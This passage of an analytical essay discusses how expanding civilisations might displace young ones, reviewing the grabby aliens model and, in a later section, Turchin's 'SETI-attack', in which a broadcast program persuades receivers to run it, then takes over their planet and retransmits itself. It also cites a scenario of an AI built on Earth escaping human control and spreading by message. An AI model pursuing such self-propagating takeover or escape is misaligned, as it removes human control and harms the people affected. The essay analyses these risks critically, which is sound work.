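A higher speed limit lets the latecomer reach more galaxies before the expansion of the universe carries them away, but it also brings its border with the other civilisation closer. The first effect is larger up to about 0.75*c*, and the second is larger above that. Distance offers little protection, because the latecomer's final volume changes by only a factor of about two whether the other civilisation starts just outside the local supercluster or 8 billion light-years away. If there are two such civilisations, each 3 billion light-years away and at right angles in the latecomer's sky, a latecomer that can travel faster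 than about 0.76*c* ends up with a border in every direction.

The latecomer in this model corresponds to a young civilisation. An expander already advancing towards it at close to the speed of light will get most of the contested space by continuing to expand, so it has less to gain from a takeover. At low speeds the young civilisation can keep much more, which makes a takeover more useful, but a fleet sent to stop it is more likely to arrive too late.

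### Travellers whose clocks run slow

Reiss and Feng (2025), in *Redshifted civilizations, galactic empires, and the Fermi paradox*, describe civilisations that live permanently on ships moving so close to the speed of light that 10,000 years pass in the galaxy for each year on board. They calculate that a civilisation using a star's entire energy output could keep tens of thousands of asteroid-sized ships moving between distant meeting points.

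Time dilation does not relax the time constraint, because *T* is measured by the young civilisation's clock. If a ship accelerates at about Earth gravity for half of a 500-light-year voyage and brakes for the other half, its crew ages about 12 years. By the time it arrives, about 1,000 years have passed on the planet since it sent the signal.

To travellers moving very close to the speed of light, a rival seems to appear quickly. Humans went from hunting and gathering to launching the Voyager probes into interstellar space in roughly 10,000 years, which would be about one year for these travellers. Their ships are also vulnerable. Hitting a stationary object of 100 kilograms would release about as much energy as the asteroid impact that ended the age of the dinosaurs, and a ship can move sideways by less than 50,000 km in a year of galactic time. Reiss and Feng conclude that these civilisations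 have strong reasons to hide, or to send out machines that eliminate possible enemies in advance.

The travellers would struggle to respond in time, because more than 800 years would pass on the planet while they discussed a new signal for a month. They would have to leave the decision to machines that stayed behind. Their fear is a reason to attack rather than colonise, and it may not apply to an artificial expander. Reiss and Feng's travellers want to cross the galaxy within a human lifetime, whereas an AI that can pause its own thinking could make the same journey more slowly and with less danger.

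### Launching without knowing *T*

An expander has to launch before it knows how long the young civilisation will stay at home. In the earlier model, with an even chance of rivalry and a 1 per cent chance of punishment, a successful takeover was worth 501 units, against expected losses of 100.1. If the fleet arrives in time with probability *p*, and a late fleet gains nothing but faces the same expected losses, the expected benefit is 501*p*. Launching is then worthwhile only if *p* is above about 20 per cent.

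Ships that travel at 0.1*c* from 300 light-years away arrive 3,300 years after the signal left. With those payoffs, the expander should send them only if it thinks the chance that the young civilisation will take at least that long to spread is more than 20 per cent. From 30 light-years away, the ships arrive after 330 years. Naudé's contact game puts the aliens near Proxima Centauri, where the signal and the voyage would take about 46 years together, so sending ships from there is easy to justify.

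The assumption that the expander can arrive in time is much harder to justify over 200 light-years, which Korhonen calculates as the distance between neighbours even in a galaxy with a million civilisations. At 0.1*c*, the delay is 2,200 years, because the target's first signal takes 200 years to reach the expander and the ships then take 2,000 years to reach the target. To arrive in time, the expander would need ships several times faster, a slow-developing target or a probe already in place. Between galaxies, only the probe would work. A message would travel faster than the ships, but its sender would still have to wait for the first signal.

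## Expansion that stops others from arising: the grabby model

An expander that waits for a signal before it launches may arrive too late. One that is already spreading colonises whatever lies in its path, so it can end a young civilisation's chance to expand before anyone knows that civilisation exists. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) built the best-known model of this kind of expansion in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. They call civilisations that spread in this way "grabby" and use them to explain why humanity seems to have appeared so early in the history of the universe.

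### Hard steps and an early arrival

The argument starts from an idea the physicist Brandon Carter published in 1983. Evolution may have to pass several "hard steps" between dead matter and a technological civilisation, each of which takes far longer on average than a planet stays habitable. If so, nearly every planet fails to produce a civilisation. The chance that a planet completes *n* hard steps within a time *T* is proportional to *T*<sup>*n*</sup>, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64.

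The same mathematics describes cancer. A human cell typically needs six or seven mutations to become cancerous, and each is very unlikely within a lifetime. But a person has about 30 trillion cells, and about 40 per cent of people develop cancer. In the same way, a universe with enough planets will produce a few civilisations.

On the planets that succeed, each hard step takes on average about the same share of the available time, however hard it was, and the time left over at the end is about one share too. Earth's history can therefore be used to estimate *n*. Hanson and colleagues give Earth a habitable period of about 5.4 billion years, with 1.1 billion remaining. If the remainder is one share, 5.4/(*n* + 1) = 1.1 and *n* is about 3.9. Life appeared roughly 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and treating that as one share gives 12.5. Earlier studies estimated *n* at roughly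 3 to 9. Hanson and colleagues use 6 as their middle estimate and consider 3 to 12 plausible, partly because the power that suits a whole galaxy tends to be higher than the power for one planet.

If life must complete several hard steps to produce a civilisation, humanity looks early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them roughly 2,000 times longer. If their planets stay habitable, life there has so much more time to complete the steps that most civilisations should arise in the distant future. With six steps, humanity is among the first 11 per cent of civilisations even if no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, and among the first 1 per cent if some stay habitable for more than a trillion.

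### Expanders as a deadline

Hanson and colleagues explain humanity's early appearance by supposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe. If so, a civilisation can arise in uncolonised space, as humanity did, only before they reach it. Planets around long-lived stars would not have a trillion years to produce such a civilisation, so humanity's early date would not be surprising.

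In the model, grabby civilisations appear at random places, and the chance that one has appeared in a given place grows as the *n*th power of time. Each expands in all directions at the same constant speed, visibly changes the space it occupies, and stops only when it meets another. The rest of the model follows from three parameters.

| Unknown | Evidence used to fix it | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
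| Power, *n* | The timing of events in Earth's history | About 6, plausibly 3 to 12 |
| How often grabby civilisations appear | Humanity's present date, treated as a typical birth date for one | Known to within a factor of about two |
| Speed of expansion | The absence of visibly altered regions in the sky | More than half the speed of light |

Hanson and colleagues use humanity's date as evidence even though humans are not grabby and may never be. They compare this to standing on a strange planet and judging, from how things bounce, that you could jump 1.3 metres instead of the usual half a metre. You can infer that gravity is weak without jumping. The inference from humanity's date requires humanity to have some chance of becoming grabby within about ten million years, and to be typical in its place and time.

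The estimate of speed comes from a selection effect. If an expander starts a billion light-years away and spreads at half the speed of light, its frontier arrives a billion years after its first light, ignoring the expansion of the universe. Anyone in its path therefore has a billion years to see it coming. At 0.9*c*, they have only about 110 million years, and few civilisations will arise in that interval. An empty sky is therefore much more likely if expanders are fast. Hanson and colleagues find that speeds below about a third of the speed of light fit the evidence badly.

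They conclude that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, and that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. At their figure of 70 million galaxies per cubic gigaparsec (a gigaparsec is about 3.26 billion light-years), neighbouring grabby civilisations would be between about 370 million and 2.5 billion light-years apart. If humanity's descendants expand too, they could meet another grabby civilisation in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. If they stay at home, the wait is about twice as long or slightly longer, because the other civilisation has to cover the whole distance.

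Olson had modelled aggressive expansion across the universe several years earlier, without hard steps. In his 2015 model, expanders appear in proportion to the number of Earth-like planets between 4.5 and 6 billion years old. In that paper he varied the rate of appearance over many orders of magnitude instead of fitting it to the date when humanity appeared. In his default scenario, expanders move at half the speed of light, and one appears every billion years in a volume equal to a cube 4.6 billion light-years across. They would have filled about 88 per cent of the universe by now. Olson chose those values because they gave convenient timescales, so the figure is only an illustration and does not contradict the 40 to 50 per cent.

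His model also covers things the grabby model leaves out, such as competition between fast and slow expanders and a delay between the arrival of probes and any visible change. The space a strategy fills depends on how often its users appear multiplied by the cube of their speed, so expanders that are ten times slower have to be a thousand times more common to fill as much space.

### Displaced without being chosen

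In their simulation of the grabby model, Hanson and colleagues scatter up to 100 million possible origins of civilisations at random through space and time, then delete each one that lies inside the region an earlier expander has already reached. The program checks this by comparing the distance between the two origins with the time the expander's frontier has had to cover it. The expanders never detect a young civilisation, estimate how dangerous it may become, or compare the gains from taking its planet with those from leaving it alone.

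Naudé's superintelligence colonises the Earth because of what humans might do later, whereas a grabby civilisation colonises it because its frontier has reached this part of space, and would do so even if the Earth were lifeless. Most of the civilisations it stops never arise, because it occupies their planets long before intelligence could evolve there.

The model assumes that grabby civilisations block others and does not derive this from their goals. Hanson and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory, and that selection favours those that do. They add that individual motives hardly matter to such a process. They also allow that an expander might trigger a decay of the vacuum, a change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything. Such a wave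 has no goals, but it would set the same deadline for others to arise as an expanding civilisation would. The model can therefore be right about who ends up with the universe without showing that blocking others is rational.

An expanding civilisation would also seldom reach another that was still alive. Suppose that for each grabby civilisation there are 1,000 that never become grabby, and that each of those lasts a million years. If the number that have ever arisen grows as the sixth power of time, only about one in 2,300 of them is still alive 14 billion years after the Big Bang. An expander would then find an average of 0.4 living young civilisations in its entire territory of at least 100,000 galaxies. It would find more if such civilisations were more common or lasted longer, but they would still be very sparse.

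The timing makes an encounter with a civilisation at humanity's stage equally unlikely. In one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, with six steps and expansion at half the speed of light, 1 per cent of grabby civilisations meet another within 19 million years of starting out. For a civilisation that stays at home, the equivalent period is about 38 million years. If arrivals are spread evenly over that period, a frontier has about a one in four million chance of reaching Earth in the next 1,000 years.

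Fast expansion also weakens the motive to colonise a young civilisation before it can expand, because the expander would take most of the contested stars anyway and would gain little more than the young civilisation's home system.

### If expanders spared inhabited systems

A grabby civilisation would lose very little by sparing an inhabited system. By Hanson and colleagues' count, which includes many small galaxies, the average galaxy has about 100 million stars, so even the smallest territory in their range contains about 10 trillion. Leaving one system alone would give up a ten-trillionth of that territory's stars. Sparing every planet with any kind of life might mean giving up more, perhaps 1 per cent if one star in a hundred had a living planet. Even a mild preference for leaving others alone could be enough for an expander to spare them, unless it feared what they might do from inside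 its territory.

The model could accommodate this better than its abstract suggests. According to the abstract, grabby civilisations prevent advanced life from appearing in their volumes. The full description allows others to be born there, but excludes them from the count because they would see that somebody else controlled their surroundings. The fit depends on whether a civilisation born inside such a territory could mistake it for an empty universe.

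| How expanders behave | Could a civilisation inside their territory see an empty sky? | What remains of the model |
|---|---|---|
| They visibly occupy everything | No, because none arises | All of it |
| They visibly occupy the space around inhabited systems | No | The dates, speeds and distances |
| They are hard to see from afar but obvious from inside | No | The dates, but neither the speed nor the distances |
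| They are hard to see even from inside | Yes | Very little, since Earth may already be inside |

In the second row, many civilisations could still arise late, on spared planets around long-lived stars, which slightly changes the explanation of humanity's early date. Humanity would be early among all civilisations, but not among those that see an empty sky. Whether that removes the puzzle depends on which group is the right comparison.

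In the third row, we cannot infer how fast expanders move from an empty-looking sky. Hanson and colleagues' estimates of when frontiers meet still hold, because they do not depend on speed. Their estimates of the distance between expanders no longer hold, because halving the speed halves that distance and leaves the pattern otherwise unchanged.

A young civilisation that is spared may keep only its home. In the second row, the expander has surrounded it, intentionally or not.

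### Whether the argument needs hard steps

*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative with no hard steps. Earth's surface may at first have been unsuitable for complex cells and animals as well as for humans. Each could evolve only once the global environment had changed enough, and those changes took geological time. On this view, humans appeared late in Earth's habitable lifetime because the conditions they needed also appeared late.

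Some evidence fits the hard-steps model. The most popular candidates for hard steps are the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and *Homo sapiens*. Mills and colleagues find that these were fairly evenly spaced, about 0.84 billion years apart on average, as the model predicts. But they question whether a step must have been improbable just because it seems to have happened only once. They describe their account as a testable alternative to the model, not a refutation of it.

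If they are right, a planet that lasts ten times as long as Earth is not a million times more likely to produce intelligence. Most civilisations might then arise within a few billion years of their stars' formation, and the date of humanity's arrival would need no special explanation. Hanson and colleagues anticipate this objection and correctly note that adding delays to the model preserves the power law as long as some hard steps remain. But delays leave less of Earth's history for hard steps to explain, and so reduce *n*. The claim that more than 99 per cent of civilisations arise after today fails if there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

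Without hard steps, a frontier could still displace young civilisations. Neither Olson's model nor Kipping's model of machines that spread between galaxies includes hard steps. But we would lose the main reason to think such expanders exist, because humanity's early date would no longer be evidence of a deadline. The absence of visible expanders would only limit how many there can be.

### Why humans are not grabby themselves

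Barta (2023), in *The Grabby Alien Observer Paradox*, argues that the model's reasoning counts against the model itself. The model relies on the self-sampling assumption, which treats humanity as a random sample from a class of observers. If late civilisations around small red stars were possible, they would be so numerous that humans should expect to be among them. Humans are not, so the model's argument is that something prevents those civilisations from arising. But if grabby civilisations fill the universe, their members should be even more numerous, and humans are not among them either.

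Suppose that for each grabby civilisation there are 1,000 young ones with 10 billion people each. If the grabby civilisation settles 100,000 galaxies and puts only 10 billion people in each, a random person has a 1 per cent chance of living in a young civilisation. *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* had reached a similar result for a single galaxy, arguing that humans should expect to belong to a large civilisation that spans it. The paper concludes that either almost no civilisations grow large or something is wrong with the reasoning.

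One way to avoid this problem is to compare humanity only with civilisations that arose independently on their own planets, which leaves out the grabby civilisations' colonies. Barta replies that this choice is arbitrary. He argues that if we may leave out grabby observers because we know we are not among them, we may also leave out observers around red stars for the same reason, and humanity would then not be early.

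The restriction seems reasonable for fitting the model's dates, since the later population of grabby civilisations, if they exist, has no bearing on when they originated. It is harder to justify when humanity's early date is used as evidence that they exist, because that evidence depends on the choice of comparison.

Another possible answer is that grabby civilisations contain few observers or none. Barta considers automated machinery that spreads without inhabitants, unconscious artificial intelligences, and a single mind that counts as only one observer, but finds these options unappealing because each would need its own explanation. They are less strange if the expander is a machine like the paperclip maximiser, which has no reason to fill its territory with separate conscious beings. Nobody knows, though, whether such a machine would itself be conscious.

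The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that other researchers have used the self-indication assumption instead, which favours hypotheses under which more observers in our position exist. Other things being equal, that would favour the hypothesis that expanders spare young civilisations rather than block them, because more young civilisations would then exist. Nobody has settled which assumption is right, so humanity's early arrival is weak evidence that expanders block all young civilisations.

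### Expansion that is hard to see

The grabby model also assumes that expanders make large and visible changes. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that expansion by machines would probably be quiet. An "AI-cosmoindustry" is AI-run industry that can maintain and extend itself away from its home planet. A civilisation with one could send small probes carrying archives, instruments or genetic material to other stars, and would not need settlers or giant structures.

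Ivliev's case rests on how little this would take. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of 4.5 × 10<sup>13</sup> joules, about as much as sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of space near Earth in nine hours. Roughly 10,000 target systems lie within 100 light-years, so a civilisation that launched one probe a year could send one to each in 10,000 years. If each successful probe then built two or three more, there could be a million to a billion outposts within a few million years.

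Ivliev concludes that a civilisation should expand if *pV* > *c*, where *p* is the chance per billion years of a catastrophe that would destroy it if it stayed in one place, *V* is the value it puts on its long-term survival, and *c* is the cost of the programme. Since *c* is tiny, almost any risk of catastrophe would justify expanding. A single old civilisation that reasoned this way could fill a large region, even if others did not.

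The inequality omits the dangers the probes create and the chance that they save nothing. Suppose *p* is 10 per cent and survival is worth a million units. If the probes have a 1 per cent chance of preserving what matters after a catastrophe, they are worth 1,000 units. But if they also carry a 0.2 per cent chance of ruin, because they turn on their makers or reveal them to an enemy, the expected loss is 2,000 units and the civilisation should not launch them. Ivliev discusses the danger of runaway replication and expects civilisations to limit how far probes can copy themselves. That would reduce the risk, but expansion is not necessarily rational just because launching probes takes few resources.

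Ivliev criticises the grabby model on the grounds that an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence against quiet expansion than against loud expansion. An infrared survey found no obvious galaxy whose inhabitants were turning most of its starlight into waste heat, but it could not have detected scattered small probes. Olson's model shows that even aggressive expanders could be hard to see. In one scenario, where probes travel at 0.94*c* and wait 800 million years before making visible changes, expanders have filled 98.8 per cent of the universe but are visible from only 2.5 per cent of the rest.

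Hanson and colleagues partly allow for this. They give up their estimate of speed but keep the rest if the changes are too subtle to have been noticed from a distance, provided humans would know if they were inside an expander's territory. If the probes are quiet, humans might not know that either. Ivliev nevertheless thinks that no old civilisation of this kind arose within reach of the solar system, because the alternatives require probes to be very sparse, well hidden or universally forbidden. But searches for small artefacts have barely begun, so finding none is not yet strong evidence that there are none.

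Quieter expanders displace others less. Ivliev's probes use few resources, and their makers might choose to watch living planets from nearby airless bodies without landing. Young civilisations could keep arising among such expanders for trillions of years. If all expanders were like this, there would be no deadline for civilisations to arise, and humanity's early appearance would again need an explanation.

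But such probes could also be in place long before a young civilisation's first signal, so distance would no longer protect it. The expander would then have to decide whether to let each young civilisation grow. Naudé describes this choice, which no expander faces in the grabby model.

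## Taking over a young civilisation by message

Besides using probes already in place, an expander could reach a young civilisation ahead of the frontier by broadcasting a message, since light travels faster than any ship. The message would be designed to bring whoever receives it under the expander's control. It might contain a program that the receivers choose to run, which would then take over their planet and use its resources for the sender. That would count as colonising, even though nobody had travelled.

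Ships can take any planet, living or dead, but a message works only on a civilisation with radio telescopes and computers, and probably only on one too inexperienced to see the danger. This is therefore the one version of Naudé's argument aimed specifically at young civilisations, and the expander uses hardly any extra resources for each one it takes. The expander also avoids the long wait for a young civilisation's first signal. If it broadcasts continuously, the message may already be passing the planet when the inhabitants build their first radio telescope.

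The idea comes from fiction. In *A for Andromeda*, a 1961 BBC series co-written by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, scientists build a computer from instructions in a radio signal, and the computer tries to take over humanity (Cooper 2026, *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*). In 2006 Richard Carrigan of the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory argued that astronomers should decontaminate any signals they found. The fullest treatment is by Alexey Turchin, a researcher on existential risk, who calls such a message a "SETI-attack", after the search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI).

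### What the sender would transmit

The attack Turchin describes in *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* has five parts: a beacon to attract attention, an introduction to the senders' language, bait, the design of a simple computer, and a program for it. Only the program is essential. The computer can be very simple because any general-purpose computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. The receivers would not have to build it, since they could simulate it in software on their own machines.

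To get the receivers to run the program, the sender might offer help, power over rivals, protection from a supposed enemy or access to a galactic network. Turchin expects that once the program controlled enough machinery, it would turn the solar system into another transmitter and send the message on. A single sender could so start a chain of takeovers that continued without it.

Sending the program over short distances takes few resources. An earlier draft, *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, quotes Carrigan's calculation that a one-megawatt transmitter could send more than 10 kilobytes a second over 50 light-years between two dishes the size of the 305-metre dish at Arecibo in Puerto Rico. At that rate, a gigabyte, Turchin's best guess for the size of a program that could learn and improve itself, would take about a day to send.

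Carrigan's transmitter points at a single target. Covering the whole sky would take roughly a billion times as much power, and the power needed also rises with the square of the distance. Sending to similar dishes a billion light-years away at the same rate would take the output of about 1,000 Suns, which an expander that held even one galaxy could easily supply.

### How far the message gets ahead of the ships

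Suppose an expander starts broadcasting when it starts to spread, and its frontier moves at speed *v*. Ignoring the expansion of the universe, the settled region and the region the signal has reached are both spheres, with radii in the ratio *v*/*c*. The share of the signal's sphere that the expander has not yet settled is

1 − (*v*/*c*)<sup>3</sup>.

| Speed of the frontier | Share of the signal's sphere not yet settled | Delay between signal and ships, 1 billion light-years away |
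|---|---|---|
| 0.5*c* | 87.5% | 1 billion years |
| 0.8*c* | 48.8% | 250 million years |
| 0.9*c* | 27.1% | 111 million years |
| 0.99*c* | 3.0% | 10 million years |

In the comments on his online article *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, Turchin used this ratio to argue that a message is about twice as effective at conquering space as ships travelling at 0.8*c*. A reader, gwern, correctly replied that radio waves do nothing to the billions of dead planets they pass, whereas a probe could use any of them. The formula gives the region in which a message could reach civilisations it could take over before the ships arrive, but most of that region may contain no such civilisations.

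The ships will also reach the unsettled part eventually, unless somebody else claims it first, so a message mainly helps the expander by removing rivals. Suppose a young civilisation a billion light-years away is about to expand at 0.9*c* when the signal arrives. The expander's frontier is then 100 million light-years away and approaching at the same speed, so without a takeover the two would meet halfway. The young civilisation would get everything within 50 million light-years of its home, and more on the far side. At the density of galaxies that Hanson and colleagues use, that is at least 1,000 galaxies, or about 100 billion stars.

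A broadcast that used up 1,000 stars would be worthwhile if it had more than about a one in 100 million chance of stopping this rival. At 0.99*c* the young civilisation would be sure of only about one galaxy, but a one in 100,000 chance would still be enough to justify the broadcast. These figures exclude any danger to the sender from being noticed.

Turchin concedes that the attack becomes useless if ships can travel between galaxies at close to the speed of light, as Armstrong and Sandberg think they can. This is slightly overstated, since the sender could still gain from the attack. But few young civilisations would receive the message, because the ships would follow closely behind it. Near-light travel is therefore a better reason for humans not to worry about such messages than for an expander not to send them.

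### Whether the receivers could read it, and would run it

The SETI Institute's *Scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* objects that the senders could not know what computers to attack. Anyone more than about 80 light-years away would not yet know that humans have computers. The receivers used in searches also average incoming signals over seconds or minutes, which would destroy any content. A message would probably make no more sense to us than a digital television signal would have made to the radio pioneer Guglielmo Marconi.

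A sender that knows nothing about the receivers' computers cannot write a virus that infects them directly. This is a much weaker objection to Turchin's scenario, in which the message describes its own computer and the receivers install the program themselves. Averaging would not protect them for long either, because astronomers who had found an artificial signal would point better instruments at it and look for content. In *Beyond the Beacon*, Garrett (2026) expects them to recognise such content gradually, perhaps long after they had announced the signal.

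It is less certain that anybody could understand the message. Garrett describes *A Sign in Space*, a project that transmitted a simulated alien message for the public to decode. Thousands of people took part and extracted the signal within days, but they needed another year to decode the image inside it, a diagram of amino acids. Humans had written that message, and they shared far more with the receivers than aliens would. But an alien sender could repeat its lessons for as long as it liked, and might have practised on other species.

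Garrett also warns that AI systems trained on human material might produce a fluent but wrong interpretation of an alien message. People could harm themselves by acting on that interpretation, but the sender would gain control only if people reconstructed its program accurately.

The receivers would then have to run the program. Turchin argues that with many receivers, somebody might run it out of greed, curiosity or fear that a rival would do so first, even if most were cautious. Suppose each group with a copy independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of running it. The chance that at least one does so is about 5 per cent with ten groups and over 99 per cent with 1,000.

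Present rules would do little to keep the number of groups small. In its *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the International Academy of Astronautics (2026) asks discoverers to publish a confirmed signal along with "any detected information content". It also asks them not to reply before international consultations, but does not explicitly forbid running a program found in the signal. Garrett, who led the work on the declaration, defends openness as protection against error and secrecy. But he points out that the declaration binds only those who accept it, and that companies and states would compete to decode and exploit anything valuable.

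Caution would help but might not be enough. Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* that nobody could be certain of making a complex message safe if understanding it required a computer. They would still read the message, because they consider the risk very small and the possible benefits very large.

Some receivers might run the program despite knowing the risk. Turchin gives the example of a civilisation with a 1 per cent chance of survival that finds a program with an even chance of saving or killing it. Running the program would raise its chance of survival to 50 per cent. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, has made a related argument based on cooperation between civilisations. A hostile sender could exploit such reasoning by posing as a rescuer, if real rescuers were common enough to make the offer believable.

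### Why nobody has found one

If an expander wants every young civilisation to find its message, humans should probably have found it by now. Turchin's own reasoning strengthens this objection. He expects a civilisation taken over by such a message to spend most of its energy passing it on, whereas humans spend about a hundred-millionth of their resources on messaging aliens. He concludes that one captured civilisation would produce around ten million times as many signals as an uncaptured one, so hostile messages could dominate even if hostile civilisations were rare. But transmitters that powerful should be easy to notice. Turchin acknowledges that competition between messages would favour strong signals from many sources, and that nobody sees such signals.

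A sender might make its signal too faint for a civilisation's first radio telescopes, so that it isn't found too early. Karl Jansky first detected radio waves from space in the early 1930s, when there were no electronic computers. If he had picked up a hostile program, people would have had years to study it before anyone could run it, and might have worked out what it was for.

The sender could not make the signal too faint, though, because then only civilisations able to defend themselves would detect it. Turchin calls a civilisation "naïve" if it has radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of its own, and thinks this stage may last only a few decades. The sender would have to choose a signal strength that species it had never met, at many different distances, would first detect during that stage. A signal that was just detectable from a billion light-years away would be a hundred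 times as strong at 100 million light-years. One broadcast would therefore reach some civilisations too early in their development and others too late.

Turchin thinks the attack would work in two situations. In one, interstellar travel is impossible and the civilisations of one galaxy try to influence each other by radio. In the other, civilisations are typically 100 million light-years apart and their ships travel at 0.1 to 0.5*c*. According to Hanson and colleagues, expanders that slow should usually be visible long before they arrive, yet we have seen none. So the attack is most plausible if expanders are slow but hard to see, as Ivliev expects of small probes. Such an expander would then have to draw attention to itself with a beacon.

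### How likely Turchin thinks it is

In the online article, Turchin estimates the chance that such a message will cause human extinction this century by multiplying six guesses:

- 10 per cent that alien civilisations exist within communication range
- 90 per cent that the attack is technically possible
- 50 per cent that somebody within range is carrying it out
- 50 per cent that humans find the message while they are still vulnerable
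- 90 per cent that somebody runs it and loses control
- 80 per cent that everyone dies as a result.

The product of Turchin's guesses is 1.62 per cent, which he rounds to about 1 per cent and considers accurate only to within a factor of ten. His fourth guess, a 50 per cent chance of finding the message in time, looks too high. He defends it on the grounds that the attack would otherwise be ineffective, but a sender could still gain from a method that usually failed. If the chance were 1 per cent, the total would be about 0.03 per cent. In the later paper, he writes that the necessary combinations of conditions are not very probable and that the risk may be regarded as minor.

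In *Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*, Turchin and Denkenberger (2018) rank listening for alien messages as the second greatest danger, after the absence of aliens. Absence ranks first because it would suggest that something destroys civilisations at about our stage. They consider the risk from physical invasion minuscule, since ships would have to arrive at just this moment in the Earth's long history.

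They also think that listening is more dangerous than sending messages. Human broadcasts can reach only nearby stars before humans have a powerful AI to defend them, while a hostile signal could come from a billion light-years away and might have been sent before humans existed. This ranking concerns the danger to humans, which can be small even if the attack is an excellent choice for any expander able to make it.

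### What the sender has to want

An agent that wants resources can use a message if a copy of itself, or a program that shares its goals, could pursue those goals anywhere. A paperclip maximiser is one example. Turchin also suggests that a sender might want to study the universe, prepare a base for its ships, or achieve immortality by transmitting its members' minds. A species that wanted living space for its own bodies would still have to travel there.

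An agent that wants only safety might also send a message. The message could contain a program that takes control, or instructions for a technology that destroys whoever uses it. Either would end the threat from a possible rival. Turchin expects destructive messages to be less common, because a destroyed civilisation cannot pass them on, but an agent seeking only safety does not need its message to spread. A message may be especially useful against a civilisation too far away for the agent's ships to reach in time.

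Broadcasting is risky for such an agent because it reveals that somebody is there. One reader of Turchin's article suggested that an expander could use both ships and messages, since ships would achieve most of the expansion and messages might add a little more. Another replied that a signal sent ahead of an invasion would warn any advanced defenders and give them time to prepare. A failed message also gives the receivers evidence of hostile intentions and perhaps a sample of advanced technology, which could set off the technological explosion the sender feared. To stay hidden, the sender could put its transmitter far from home, but it would have to get the transmitter there unnoticed.

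The earlier inequality shows how much a sender's existing exposure matters. In its first example, a takeover was worth 501 units and punishment would take away 10,000. If broadcasting adds 1 percentage point to a hidden sender's risk of punishment, the expected loss is 100 units, so the message needs about a 20 per cent chance of success. If the sender is an expander that is already conspicuous, broadcasting might add only one chance in 100,000, for an expected loss of 0.1 units. A 0.02 per cent chance of success is then enough, provided the transmission itself uses few resources.

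Young civilisations could defeat this strategy by refusing to run programs from strangers. In *Warning Aliens About the Dangerous AI We Might Create* (2025), James Miller and Turchin consider an AI built on Earth that escapes human control and tries to spread by message. They propose that, before this can happen, humans warn other civilisations never to run code from Earth. If the AI expected the warning to work, it would gain less by seizing the planet and might be slightly less willing to risk trying. But the warning would have to arrive before the hostile message, and its recipients would have to understand and believe it.

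## Other courses open to the expander and to the young civilisation

A fleet, a strike and a hostile message all end a young civilisation's independence. An expander that mainly wants the nearby stars may be able to get almost all of them without ending that independence. If it can, it has little reason to colonise the civilisation's planet.

### Taking the stars and leaving the planet

In the earlier example, the young civilisation had an even chance of spreading and taking stars worth 1,000 units, and its home system was worth 1. Taking the planet was therefore worth 501 units before any losses. If the expander instead surrounds the civilisation and so keeps 99 per cent of the contested stars, it gains 0.99 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 495 units. Taking the planet gains only 6 units more, which must outweigh its drawbacks, such as the effort of conquest and occupation, any extra risk of punishment,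 and the loss of whatever the inhabitants are worth to the expander alive.

Punishment would take away 10,000 units, so the planet is not worth taking if taking it raises the chance of punishment by more than 0.06 percentage points. An expander that values the living civilisation as much as seven ordinary systems should surround it even if nobody is watching. Surrounding it may also take few extra resources, because the expander wants the stars around it anyway and only has to settle them sooner.

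But the inhabitants can keep growing at home. Sandberg calculates that one solar system contains enough matter to launch probes to every star within reach. A ring of settled systems does not stop probes that fly past it, so the expander would have to shoot them down or claim their destinations first. The inhabitants might also build weapons and attack their neighbours later. The table shows how much these failures matter, before subtracting the resources each course uses or the risk of punishment.

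| What happens | Surrounding is worth | Taking the planet is worth | Extra chance of punishment that cancels the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The expander keeps 99% of the contested stars | 495 | 501 | 0.06 points |
| The inhabitants break out and take a tenth of the stars | 450 | 501 | 0.51 points |
| The expander keeps 99%, but there is a 1% chance that the inhabitants later destroy 10,000 units | 395 | 501 | 1.06 points |
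| If the inhabitants expand, they claim half of the stars before the expander arrives | 247.5 | 251 | 0.035 points |

If the young civilisation has already launched probes when the expander arrives, taking its planet will not turn them back, and an expander with faster ships would do better to race them to their targets. The risk of a later attack is a much stronger reason to take the planet. That risk depends on whether a mature civilisation that holds a single system could seriously hurt a neighbour that holds thousands.

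### Whether settled neighbours would go to war

The philosopher Émile P. Torres expects neighbours in space to fight. In the Nautilus article *Why We Should Think Twice About Colonizing Space* (2018), which summarises a paper in *Futures*, Torres argues that humans who settled different planets would evolve, and redesign themselves, into many species with different minds and cultures. These species could then distrust one another's defences and fall into a Hobbesian trap, in which each side is tempted to attack first because it fears the other will.

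On Earth, governments keep such fears in check, but a government in space could not act in time. A ship that left in 2018 at a quarter of the speed of light would not reach Gliese 581 d, about 20 light-years away, until around 2098. Torres thinks deterrence would fail too, because a victim with a huge number of neighbours could not tell which had attacked it, and because new weapons have often outpaced defences. *Thomas Hobbes in Space* (2018), a commentary on the paper, quotes its conclusion that "the longer the delay, the better" for colonising space.

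Torres took inspiration from the political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose book *Dark Skies* makes a similar case. According to *Is Space Colonization Desirable?*, a review of the book, Deudney's approach would mean postponing the colonisation of Mars and strengthening the Outer Space Treaty.

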